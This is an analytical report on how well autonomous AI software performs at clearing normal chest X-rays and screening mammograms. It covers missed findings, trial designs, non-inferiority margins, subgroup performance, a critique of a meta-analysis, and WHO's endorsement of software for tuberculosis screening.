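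Doctors often want to know whether a film shows anything new, especially if the patient has old scars or has had a recent operation. But software can define normal as "no new finding" only if it compares the film with earlier ones, and the product in the Dutch study did not. It scored ten kinds of abnormality on a single frontal film, and the researchers treated the film as normal if all ten scores were low. A disease outside those ten might not raise any of the scores. The researchers suspect that the product missed the mass for this reason, since it checked for widening only in the upper part of the space between the lungs.

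Nash and colleagues want the boundaries of "normal" to be set by professional consensus or by regulators before anyone uses such software. They also want makers to disclose the definition behind their figures. Until there is a consensus, a hospital should write its own list of findings that the software may leave unreported and have the maker's results recalculated against it. A healed rib fracture could go on the list for most patients, but perhaps not in a clinic where doctors look for signs of abuse.

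### Weighing misses by harm

A count of errors gives an overlooked scar the same weight as an overlooked tumour. The Danish researchers therefore had a chest radiologist grade each miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the original report. A miss was clinically insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but didn't call for action, and clinically significant if it did. It was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor, checked the patient's file or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging.

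Louis Plesner's team then set the software's threshold so that it missed 158 abnormal films, as many as the reports had. The software's misses were more severe on average. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's condition when they read a film. He concludes that software must be more sensitive than radiologists to keep patients equally safe.

It is better to publish the number of misses in each grade and set a separate limit for critical ones than to combine the grades into a single score. A combined score might count a critical miss as ten insignificant ones, for example, but its readers could not see the value judgment behind that weighting. Even reported separately, the grades record what one radiologist would have done, not what happened to the patient.

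For mammograms, the nearest equivalent is the type of cancer. The British evaluation counted invasive cancers and high-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts as higher-risk. Of the 40 cancers lost in its simulation, 35 were in this group, so the losses were not mostly harmless tumours.

### What each study design can prove

The designs below run from the weakest to the strongest for deciding whether software may clear examinations.

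| Design | What happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The software scores old images with known diagnoses | It can separate normal from abnormal images | Whether it works on current equipment and patients |
| Simulation | Researchers replay old cases through a new workflow | How much work it might save and which known cancers would go unread | How readers behave when their work changes |
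| Silent trial | The software runs on live examinations without affecting care | It works with the site's equipment, patients and computer systems | What happens when staff rely on it |
| Paired trial | Humans and software both read each examination, and either can prompt further tests | Which of them finds more disease in the same people | Whether patients do better, since all of them get both |
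| Randomised trial with interval cancers | Chance decides which women get the new workflow | Whether the new workflow leaves more cancers to appear later | Rare cancers, small subgroups and later software versions |

A threshold set on old images may not suit current ones, however many old images were used. For the silent trial of Google's software, researchers set the thresholds on images from around 2016 and then ran the software in 2023 and 2024. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, so the researchers had to raise the threshold. This error would have caused too many recalls, but if scores shifted the other way, rule-out software would clear more cancers.

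Live running also exposes failures unrelated to image reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which an old coding error stopped 29% of women's images from reaching the software. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Rickaby, Malamateniou and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites. It ran for a year, long enough to include winter infections and summer staffing.

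A paired trial goes further because a woman flagged only by the software can have further tests, including a biopsy, to check whether it was right. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, lists the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, with 55,581 examinations, as a paired non-inferiority study. Such trials still rely on follow-up to find cancers that neither reader flagged.

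Only a randomised trial can show how a new workflow affects patients, and the benefit may be smaller than hoped. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts, software moved suspicious films up the queue on some days and not on others. Reports came back faster, but patients did not start treatment sooner or have earlier-stage cancers at diagnosis, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. The delays came after the report, in steps such as getting CT appointments and clinic slots.

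The Swedish MASAI trial is the model to follow for mammograms. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared interval cancers between the trial's two randomised groups. The trial has the strongest design in the table, but radiologists still read every mammogram, so it did not test AI clearing examinations on its own.

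By this ranking, most evidence on clearing chest X-rays is weak. Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, nine of them retrospective. They judged five to be at high risk of bias and rated the overall certainty of the evidence as low, yet concluded that the software is ready for clinical use. Their average share of cleared films, 42%, is also unreliable, because for the Dutch study they used the share of normal films that the software cleared, 53%, instead of the share of all films, 19%.

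### How much worse is acceptable

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than the non-inferiority margin, an amount the researchers fix in advance. They estimate the difference and its confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data. The new method passes if even the unfavourable end of that range is inside the margin, so it can pass while being somewhat worse.

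The British evaluation used a margin of five percentage points for sensitivity and specificity, which its trial management group agreed before the study began. The researchers call this stringent compared with earlier breast screening studies. In the example of 100,000 women, five points of sensitivity is about 32 of the 630 detectable cancers. The rule-out system that missed 19 would pass, because the upper bound on its miss rate is below 5%.

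A margin in percentage points means little until someone converts it into a number of women. The same five-point margin allows more missed cancers if the reference standard includes cancers found later. The British evaluation counted about 1,725 cancers per 100,000 women over its 39 months, and 5% of those is 86.

Trials that count interval cancers usually have wide confidence intervals because these cancers are rare. MASAI had 105,915 participants. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 participants in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 if the groups were about equal in size. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its margin, so the margin must have allowed an increase of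 at least 18%, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

A wider margin makes a trial smaller and cheaper, so a maker has an interest in one. A hospital that is short of radiologists has a similar interest. The body responsible for the screening programme should set the margin after consulting the people it screens, and publish it as a number of missed cancers before the trial starts. The British evaluation took a step towards this by including two members of its patient and public group on its steering committee.

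Each new version of the software must also be compared with human readers. If each version only has to come within two percentage points of the previous version's sensitivity, three updates could lower sensitivity by six points even though each one passed its test.

### Subgroups, poor images and unusual cases

A system can perform well on average but poorly in a small subgroup. The researchers who tested Google's software estimate that a study needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. They estimate that finding that many would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their own data, 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

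Even data from 115,973 women included too few cancers in some groups. Only 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer, so the software's sensitivity for them could have been anywhere from equal to the first reader's to 16 percentage points lower. The data showed no general pattern of unfairness, but ethnicity records were often incomplete. A programme that cannot gather enough cancers in a group can pool data with other programmes, or keep human readers for that group until it has enough.

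An AI system's performance depends on the equipment as well as the people. Google's software would have recalled 10.9% of women on one newer model of mammography machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. The software's maker therefore needs to show results for each type of machine the hospital uses, including its image-processing settings.

Studies also exclude many examinations that hospitals have to read. The British evaluation excluded women with breast implants, poor-quality images and non-standard views, and the software in GEMINI did not read 10.4% of the mammograms it received because they met its exclusion criteria. The Dutch chest study excluded children and films taken at the bedside. Such exclusions are reasonable if the software recognises these images and sends them to a radiologist every time. The maker should prove that it does, using a test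 set with many rotated patients, cropped films and missing views.

Rare diseases need their own test set. An ordinary series of films will not contain 300 cases of air leaking into the space around the heart, so researchers have to collect them from many hospitals. Such a collection can show whether the software flags a rare condition at all, but researchers cannot use it to estimate predictive values, because the mix of cases is artificial.

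### How high to set the bar

One view is that the software should match an average radiologist. The British evaluation mainly compared the software with the first reader, because that seemed the fairest stand-in for a typical human, and Nash and colleagues propose that chest X-ray software should be non-inferior to the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards. The reasoning is that patients get the care that exists, not an ideal version of it. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. A slightly less accurate report today could help some of those patients more than a better one next month.

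Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) wrote *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* after software for grading knee arthritis got its first patient wrong at their Copenhagen hospital. They polled 44 colleagues, who would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from humans but only 6.8% from software. In an earlier test, the software had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had 10% to 14%. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that the acceptable error rate for software should "not necessarily" be lower, provided that the software meets reasonable standards and helps departments that lack staff. But a wrong arthritis grade rarely endangers anyone, so their argument is weaker for software that could miss a cancer.

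There is a strong case that software should have to match double reading before it reads mammograms alone. When software clears a mammogram, it replaces both readers and any arbitration between them, so matching one reader would lower the standard of care wherever women now get two. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) write in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK. This counts against software reading every mammogram alone, but it does not rule out software clearing the least suspicious ones if it can send anything doubtful to the readers.

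Others want software to do better than any arrangement of human readers, because its errors repeat. Two of the Swedish women interviewed in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) pointed out that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a systematic fault in software could be catastrophic. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021) found that 64% of respondents wanted software for disease screening to outperform the average specialist.

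If software and radiologists each miss 19 cancers per 100,000 women, the same number of women are harmed, even if the software repeats the same mistake. But software may keep missing the same type of tumour at every site that uses it, and may miss it again in the same woman at her next screen, when a different human reader might have noticed it. A repeated fault is also easier to correct, since one update can fix it everywhere, but somebody has to find it first. That is unlikely if nobody looks at any of the examinations the software has cleared.

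Vasilev and colleagues suggest having two independent products check every film and clearing it only if both classify it as normal. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. If each product missed 3% of abnormal films and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss about 0.1%. But a faint tumour is hard for both to detect, so the gain would be smaller, and a hospital would have to measure it. Patients might accept such a check. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease* (2026), people with this eye condition cared about the error rate and about having a second check, but hardly minded whether a human or software did it.

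In December 2025, Klenske reported for RSNA on a debate between radiologists Warren Gefter and Saurabh Jha. Gefter called fully autonomous reading of chest X-rays a "pipe dream" because software lacks the reasoning and context for complex cases. Jha argued that having a radiologist check every film would defeat the purpose of using AI. They were debating software that reads every film, whereas rule-out software is supposed to send complex cases to a radiologist. Gefter's objection therefore applies to rule-out software only when it misclassifies a complex film as simple.

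The fairest minimum standard is the performance of the reading that the software replaces, which is double reading with arbitration for mammograms in most of Europe and usually a single reporter for chest X-rays. The Danish finding about severity justifies a stricter limit on critical misses than on other misses. The case for a standard above this minimum is strongest where a hospital does not plan to have radiologists read a sample of the examinations the software clears, because a repeated error could then go undetected for years.

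## How often software misses disease on chest X-rays it calls normal

In the two largest tests on British hospital films, software missed a clinically significant finding on between one in 400 and one in 650 of the films it called normal. Danish researchers compared the software with radiologists on the same films and found that the software missed fewer critical findings when it was set to a cautious threshold. But all these tests used old films or ran in the background, and no hospital appears to have published what happened to patients whose chest X-rays no radiologist had read.

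### ChestLink and Danish radiologists on the same films

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested software on the chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the software as ChestLink version 2.6. Two chest radiologists labelled each X-ray, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 429 X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical findings.

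ChestLink cleared 130 films. Of these, 120 were normal, which is 28% of the normal films and 7.8% of all films. The other 10, or one cleared film in 13, were abnormal, which gives a sensitivity of 99.1%. In nine of the 10, the abnormality was minor. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) shows four of them, with an extra rib in the neck, slight wear in the spine and a thin strip of collapsed lung. The hospitals' radiologists had also reported those four films as normal.

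The one critical miss was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The radiologist had also reported his film as normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the infection. Clearing these 130 films would therefore have missed no critical finding that the radiologists had caught. With so few films, though, the true rate of critical misses could be as high as 3.6% of cleared films.

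The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. The first figure understates the radiologists' performance because the expert panel recorded every abnormality, whereas a radiologist reporting on a patient with a cough may see a worn vertebra and leave it out. This is less likely to explain the second figure, which means that the reports missed critical findings on 39 of 597 films.

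That comparison does not show that ChestLink reads films better, because it achieved its sensitivity by sending 1,399 of the 1,529 films, more than nine in ten, to radiologists. Sending a film on means only that the software could not classify it as normal with enough confidence, so a radiologist who overlooked a critical finding on that film might well overlook it again. The software did choose well which 130 films to clear. If it had picked 130 at random, about 94 would have been abnormal and about 52 would have had critical findings.

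ChestLink cleared a larger share of outpatients' films, 11.6%, because fewer of those patients were ill.

### How serious the misses are

The same group tested a second product in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024). AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* identifies it as Annalise Enterprise CXR, version 2.2, which scores many findings. For the study, the maker combined 85 of the scores into one per film, an off-label use. The 1,961 films came from four Danish hospitals in January 2020, the same month as the ChestLink films, so the two studies may share many patients.

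The sensitivity of the radiologists' reports was 87.2%, higher than in the first study, probably mainly because films with only harmless findings counted as normal this time.

The researchers tried three cautious thresholds. The numbers of missed films below follow from the published percentages.

| Sensitivity | Abnormal films missed, out of 1,231 | Normal films cleared, out of 730 | Share of all films cleared |
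|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 179 | 9% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 | 18% |
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 | 21% |

At the second threshold, the software clears 165 more normal films than at the first and misses about 11 more abnormal ones. At the third, it clears only 41 more normal films than at the second and misses about 13 more abnormal ones, a much worse trade-off. One of those extra misses was a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, according to RSNA. The hospital's radiologist had reported it, and the patient went for a CT scan. The only miss at the strictest threshold was a recent rib fracture, which the radiologist had also missed.

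At the looser threshold where the software and the reports each missed 158 films, the misses had these grades:

| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

Only the difference in critical misses is too large to explain by chance. A hospital that only required the software to match its radiologists' sensitivity could therefore have about twice as many critical misses on the same films. In Plesner and colleagues' data, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to have no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports. That figure comes from one product and a few hundred misses at most, and one radiologist graded their severity, so it is only a starting point for another hospital's own test.

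### A year of films at five NHS sites

The largest recent test on hospital patients is the silent trial in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026). It ran a later version of the Annalise software on 63,083 films over 12 months. The software classified 12,422 films (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%.

A language program sorted the human reports into normal and abnormal. For about 750 of the films that the software called normal, the program labelled the human report abnormal. Experts reviewed these disagreements, set aside 412 in which the program had mislabelled the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

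Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 films. But the software sent most of those films to a human, so it could not cause a miss by clearing them. Among the 12,422 films it would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. A department that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year could expect about 49 such misses, or roughly one a week.

Because the experts reviewed disagreements between the software and the human reports, these 31 were findings that the human reports had flagged. If the software had cleared these films alone, the findings would have been missed, at least until the patient's own doctor looked at the film or ordered another test. Diseases that both the software and the human reporter overlooked would add to the true number of misses, but not to the number caused by letting the software clear films alone.

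In the NHS, the software cleared 35% of normal films at a sensitivity of 97%, while the earlier version cleared 53% at 98% in Denmark. Some of the gap probably comes from the mislabelled reports and from the special scoring that the maker set up for the Danish study. A hospital that planned its staffing around the Danish figures would still overestimate the work saved.

University Hospital Birmingham has run the largest British test of ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes results on 82,761 films. Clinicians had reported 37,048 as normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of those, or 26.5%. It also cleared 426 films that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the researchers judged 15 of those misses clinically significant. That is about one significant miss in 650 cleared films, slightly better than in the NHS silent trial, though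 the two teams may have defined "significant" differently.

The test was retrospective and used films from 2018. Aditya Kale, who leads the hospital's audits of medical algorithms, gives figures for a larger set in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of ChestLink's maker, Oxipit. The hospital took nearly 200,000 chest X-rays in the year, but only 140,000 were within ChestLink's scope, and the software cleared just under 15,000. Kale describes this as a 10.5% reduction in workload, but it is about 7.5% of all the chest X-rays the hospital took.

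Kale says the disagreement rate fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant reviewed the disagreements. He describes this as ChestLink missing only 1% of abnormal cases. In AuntMinnie's figures, however, the 426 disagreements are 4% of the films ChestLink cleared, so the 1% is probably also a share of cleared films rather than abnormal films. If so, it does not measure sensitivity. The study seems to have been published only as a conference abstract, *AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025), so outsiders cannot yet check how the team graded the 15 significant misses.

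### Three screening programmes with almost the same miss rate

Clearing films saves most when nearly everyone examined is healthy, as in mass screening. Vasilev and colleagues include three very large sets of such films in their review. One comes from preventive check-ups in Moscow, one from visa centres in the United Arab Emirates, and one from Indian health services. The review gives these counts:

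| | Moscow | Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 575,549 | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Films counted as abnormal | 260,348 (45%) | 19,632 (1.5%) | 3,033 (0.3%) |
| Films cleared | 315,491 (55%) | 936,252 (71.5%) | 1,010,825 (99.8%) |
| Abnormal films cleared | 290 | 749 | 1,011 |
| Misses as a share of cleared films | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity | 99.9% | 96.2% | 66.7% |

The three programmes look equally safe if one counts misses as a share of cleared films. Yet the Indian software missed one abnormal film in three, and the Emirati software missed one in 26. Three quantities determine the share:

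misses as a share of cleared films = share of films that are abnormal × share of abnormal films missed ÷ share of films cleared

For India, that is 0.3% × 33.3% ÷ 99.8%, or 0.10%. For the Emirates, it is 1.5% × 3.8% ÷ 71.5%, or 0.08%. The software that read the Indian films missed disease almost nine times as often, but the two results are close, largely because disease was one-fifth as common on those films.

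Comparing the software with random clearing separates the two better. In the Emirates, 1.5% of randomly cleared films would have been abnormal, and the software cut that rate by a factor of about 19. In India, 0.3% would have been abnormal, and the software cut the rate by a factor of three. About 7.7% of the films ChestLink cleared in Denmark were abnormal, nearly 100 times the Emirati rate, although its sensitivity was higher. The rate was higher because most of the Danish patients had something wrong with their chests, while most visa applicants did not.

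The reviewers calculated the numbers in all three rows from the sensitivity, specificity and other percentages that each study had published, rather than counting films directly. The Indian figures give a sensitivity of exactly two-thirds (2,022 of 3,033), which looks like a result of that method. They also include only four false alarms among a million normal films. That would be strange for rule-out software, because its makers normally accept many false alarms to avoid missing disease. Either the developers set the Indian software to flag only obvious disease, or the reconstruction is wrong. The Indian row is therefore more useful as an example of the calculation than as a measure of the software's performance.

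The Moscow row is the least believable. It shows no false positives, which would mean that all 260,058 films the software sent to radiologists were abnormal. It also puts the share of abnormal films at 45% among people attending preventive check-ups, whereas the review's introduction gives a range of 1% to 20% for abnormalities on chest X-rays.

Somebody may have counted every film sent to a radiologist as a correctly detected abnormality, which would explain both oddities. The 45% would then be the share of films that the software did not clear, whether or not those films showed disease. If 1% to 20% of people were ill, the range given in the review, and the software missed only the 290 cases counted, its sensitivity would be between 95.0% and 99.7% and its specificity between 55% and 69%. The software would still be useful, but its results would be similar to those of other products rather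 than nearly perfect as reported in the table.

### Why the 2026 review does not settle the question

Vasilev and colleagues pool the 11 studies in their review into a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, and conclude that the software is "ready to be implemented in clinical practice". The pooled sensitivity is plausible, because the median across the review's 12 datasets (one study contributes two) is about 97%. The suspect Moscow and Indian figures hardly affect that median.

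The pooled specificity is not plausible. The median of the 12 rows is 71%, and nine are below 80%. The pooled figure is much higher largely because the Moscow and Indian rows both round to 100%. Its confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the software could spare radiologists anywhere from about half of the normal films to nearly all of them.

The checks on the pooled result add to the doubt. When the reviewers repeated the analysis without the two studies that had the best combined results, the specificity rose to 97.5%, though it should have fallen. They also report that the difference between general and hospital populations explains all the variation between studies, and give the general group a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100%. That group includes the Indian software, with a sensitivity of 66.7%, and a Korean study with a specificity of 47.9%, but the Moscow figures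 seem to have outweighed both.

The review's table also misstates the share of films cleared for other studies besides the Dutch one. For ChestLink in Denmark, it gives 28.0%, which is the share of *normal* films cleared. The software cleared about 8% of all films. For a study in East Kent, it gives 39.3%, which is the share of films that were normal. The software cleared about 27%. The review's overall figure of 42.3% is the simple mean of the 12 rows, not a weighted average as the review says, so a study of 810 films counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of films would give about 77%, mostly because of the Indian row. Neither average can help a hospital predict how many of its own films the software would clear.

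Several of the reviewers work at a research centre of the Moscow health department, and the Moscow dataset comes from the city's programme for testing AI in radiology. At least three reviewers, including Vasilev, also wrote the Moscow study. The reviewers rated that study at low risk of bias, used its figure of 54.8% of films cleared as the benchmark for what others should expect, and took from it the estimate that clearing films cuts costs by 43.7%. This doesn't show bad faith, and the reviewers do ask for more studies in live practice. But researchers with no part in the Moscow programme should have assessed the study, and they would probably have questioned a specificity of 100%.

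The review also reports that software outperformed radiologists in all three studies that compared them, including the first Danish study. In another of the three, on one set of hospital films, the software had a sensitivity of 98% and the radiologists 48%. But the software's specificity was only 38%, compared with the radiologists' 96%, so it flagged nearly two-thirds of the normal films. Radiologists would also miss less disease if they treated most normal films as suspicious, but they would send many healthy people for CT scans. Low specificity is acceptable for rule-out because a person then reads the flagged films, but it would not be acceptable in software that reported every film alone.

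### Which diseases software tends to miss

A chest X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so ribs, heart, blood vessels and diaphragm cover parts of the lungs. Small nodules, which can be early lung cancers, are faint and may lie behind a rib or the heart. Masses in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, can blend into the outline of the heart and large vessels. Storey and colleagues found that most of the misses in the NHS trial involved subtle or overlapping lesions. The mass the software missed in the Dutch study lay beside the root of the left lung, where a slight bulge can be mistaken for a normal vessel.

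Software with careful thresholds misses few patients with disease, so much of the evidence about which diseases it misses comes from single cases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* gives larger numbers for ChestEye, another Oxipit product, which labels individual findings. The study tested the software on 1,470 patients, nearly all outpatients.

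| Finding | Films with the finding | Films on which ChestEye detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 116 | 29 (25%) |
| Nodules | 65 | 36 (55%) |
| Interstitial markings (fine lines in the lung tissue) | 61 | 19 (31%) |
| Fluid around the lung | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Consolidation (dense patches, often pneumonia) | 14 | 7 (50%) |

The study also included five cases of tuberculosis and one collapsed lung. ChestEye detected all six, but six cases are too few to show that it detects these conditions reliably.

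The software missed enlarged hearts most often, but the nodules it missed matter more. Doctors often already know that a patient has heart disease, whereas a missed nodule may be the only sign of a cancer that surgeons could still remove.

ChestEye also reported "no cardiopulmonary findings" on 93 of 263 films that did have findings, or 35%, while ChestLink cleared 1% of the abnormal films in Denmark. The patients and reference standards differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the products' different tasks. ChestLink can leave a film with a faint shadow to a radiologist without identifying the shadow, and clear only the films it scores as most clearly normal. A hospital should therefore not use results from one of a company's products as evidence for another, even if both read chest X-rays.

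A buyer needs to know how many of the films the software called normal showed a nodule, and how many showed a mediastinal mass. A maker could quote a high sensitivity for "any abnormality" that comes largely from detecting enlarged hearts, fluid and old scars, which are common in older patients and make a film easier to flag.

### Errors by age, sex and ethnicity

Blake, Das and colleagues (2023) tested software called qXR on 993 films from East Kent in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays*. Most of the researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR. The software flagged 601 of 603 abnormal films and cleared 263 of 390 normal ones. The standard was strict, because a film counted as abnormal if either of two radiologists thought so, and they disagreed on 167 films. But researchers know much less about who is most likely to have a disease missed.

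Blake and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance by age, sex, type of patient or make of X-ray machine, and they describe the software as robust across these groups. There were only two misses, too few to support that description for missed disease. Even if men and women were equally at risk, both misses would fall in the same sex half the time. A difference of several percentage points in sensitivity between the sexes could easily have gone unnoticed.

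The software marked non-specific changes of old age as abnormal, along with implants and medical devices. This sends more older people's films to radiologists, which protects those patients but saves less work in a hospital with an elderly population. Younger adults' films are more likely to go unread by a radiologist. Their risk depends on how well the software recognises diseases that appear in otherwise healthy chests, such as enlarged lymph nodes from a lymphoma. The average patient in the East Kent study was 65, so its results may not apply as well to younger adults.

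Blake and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups, and the headline results of the Danish, NHS and Birmingham studies do not break down misses by ethnicity. Such a breakdown would be difficult even in the NHS trial, which had only 31 significant misses. If a group made up 5% of its patients, we would expect one or two of those misses in that group, too few to distinguish a normal rate from one three times as high.

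Most studies in the review included only adults, so a hospital cannot use their results to justify letting the software clear children's X-rays.

### What is known from sites that leave films unread

ChestLink has had its European certificate since 2022, but no published study appears to have measured missed disease at any hospital that uses it to report films without a radiologist reading them. The available figures come from its maker or from people repeating claims about it, and they give the share of films it cleared.

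Even Oxipit's own figures are higher than the independent tests support. Its *UKIO 2024 highlights* claims that ChestLink automates up to 40% of normal films, but ChestLink cleared 28% in Denmark and 23% to 27% in Birmingham. Oxipit also says that up to 80% of films in primary care may show no abnormality. Multiplying these two maximums gives 32% of all films, which is below even the low end of Hughes's range of 40% to 80% of cases at ChestLink sites. At the Danish rate, a primary-care service with 80% normal films could expect ChestLink to clear about 22% of all its films.

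Birmingham's results were encouraging, but it had not gone live when Kale was interviewed. He said that moving straight to full use "might be a step too far at this point", and wanted to run the software in the background first. He also said that faster reports might not improve patients' health, and that separate evidence was needed on whether they do.

Some figures exist for what happens after a hospital introduces triage software, but they do not measure missed disease. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI chest x-ray triage tool linked to fewer pulmonology referrals* compares about 5,100 chest X-rays from before the change with about 5,100 from after it. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 5.5% to 4.2% of X-rays, while the use of chest CT barely changed. Doctors could have sent fewer healthy people to specialists, or some people with lung disease could have missed a referral they needed. Only follow-up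 of the patients who were not referred could distinguish between these explanations.

ChestLink's earliest users could do that kind of follow-up now. They may have several years of cleared films, and could check how many of the patients had a CT scan, an emergency admission or a lung cancer diagnosis within 12 months. Radiologists could then reread the films of patients who fell ill and count how many already showed the disease. These films would be mixed with those of patients who stayed well, so that the radiologists did not know which were which.

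## Tuberculosis screening, where software may replace the reader

Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" for one task, looking for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO already recommends screening for the disease. It covers both screening, which looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care, and triage, which here means deciding which patients at a clinic need a tuberculosis test. WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the wording unchanged.

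The software takes over only the radiologist's decision. In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) expects a trained radiographer to take the X-ray, check its quality and look for implants or foreign objects that could cause errors in the software's reading. The radiographer therefore sees every image but does not check it for disease.

### The products and the human readers

The expert panel behind the recommendation reviewed three products, CAD4TB, Lunit Insight CXR and qXR, without knowing which was which. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that each product was set to a threshold at which it caught 90% of laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis cases. The panel compared each product's specificity with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies. Results for both software and readers varied widely between settings, and the two ranges overlapped substantially,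 so the panel saw little difference between software and readers.

Overlapping ranges are weaker evidence than a non-inferiority trial, since software could be worse than the readers at every site and the ranges could still overlap. But the panel also noted that in many places the person reading the X-ray is a general practitioner with no radiology training, who may be less accurate than the readers in those studies. In some places nobody is available to read it.

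Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) compared five products with human readers in Bangladesh in *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*. The makers have since released newer versions, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

WHO invited manufacturers to submit newer software in 2024. FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own collection of X-rays, and six met WHO's standards, according to the patient organisation EATG's copy of the announcement, *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, a study from Mozambique, lists qXR version 4.0 among the six.

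In 2026 WHO also opened a pilot of prequalification, its quality check for medical products, to tuberculosis software. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* limits the pilot to products meant to replace the human reader. The draft specification does not require makers to prove that patients benefit, and leaves that question to health ministries and the people who run screening programmes.

### From X-ray to sputum test

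The software gives each digital X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product. According to the Ministry of Health Malaysia's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, it also marks the suspicious area on a second copy of the image. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it coughs up sputum for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. People with lower scores usually go home without a sputum test.

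The best recent evidence on how this works outside clinics comes from Uganda. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people who had X-rays at health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. The programme used qXR 3.2, which scores X-rays from 0 to 1.

Even among people who scored 0.9 or more, only 24% tested positive for tuberculosis. If the score had been the final diagnosis, about three in four of them might have started months of drug treatment without a positive test. When a sputum test follows, a false alarm leads only to that test and some worry, so a programme can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. There is no such second step when software issues a final report that no radiologist reads.

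The sputum test makes errors too, and about one in ten of the Ugandans asked for sputum could not produce any. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* describes four people whose tuberculosis showed up only in a laboratory culture, after their first Xpert test was negative or they could not produce a sample. A negative test after a high score therefore lowers the chance of tuberculosis but does not exclude it. WHO now recommends tongue swabs for adults and adolescents who cannot produce sputum, but warns on its *Tuberculosis* pages that swabs are less sensitive.

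### Two thresholds for 10,000 people

The maker of qXR recommends a threshold of 0.5. At that setting, Sung and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At a threshold of 0.1, sensitivity rises to 89.9% and specificity falls to 83.6%.

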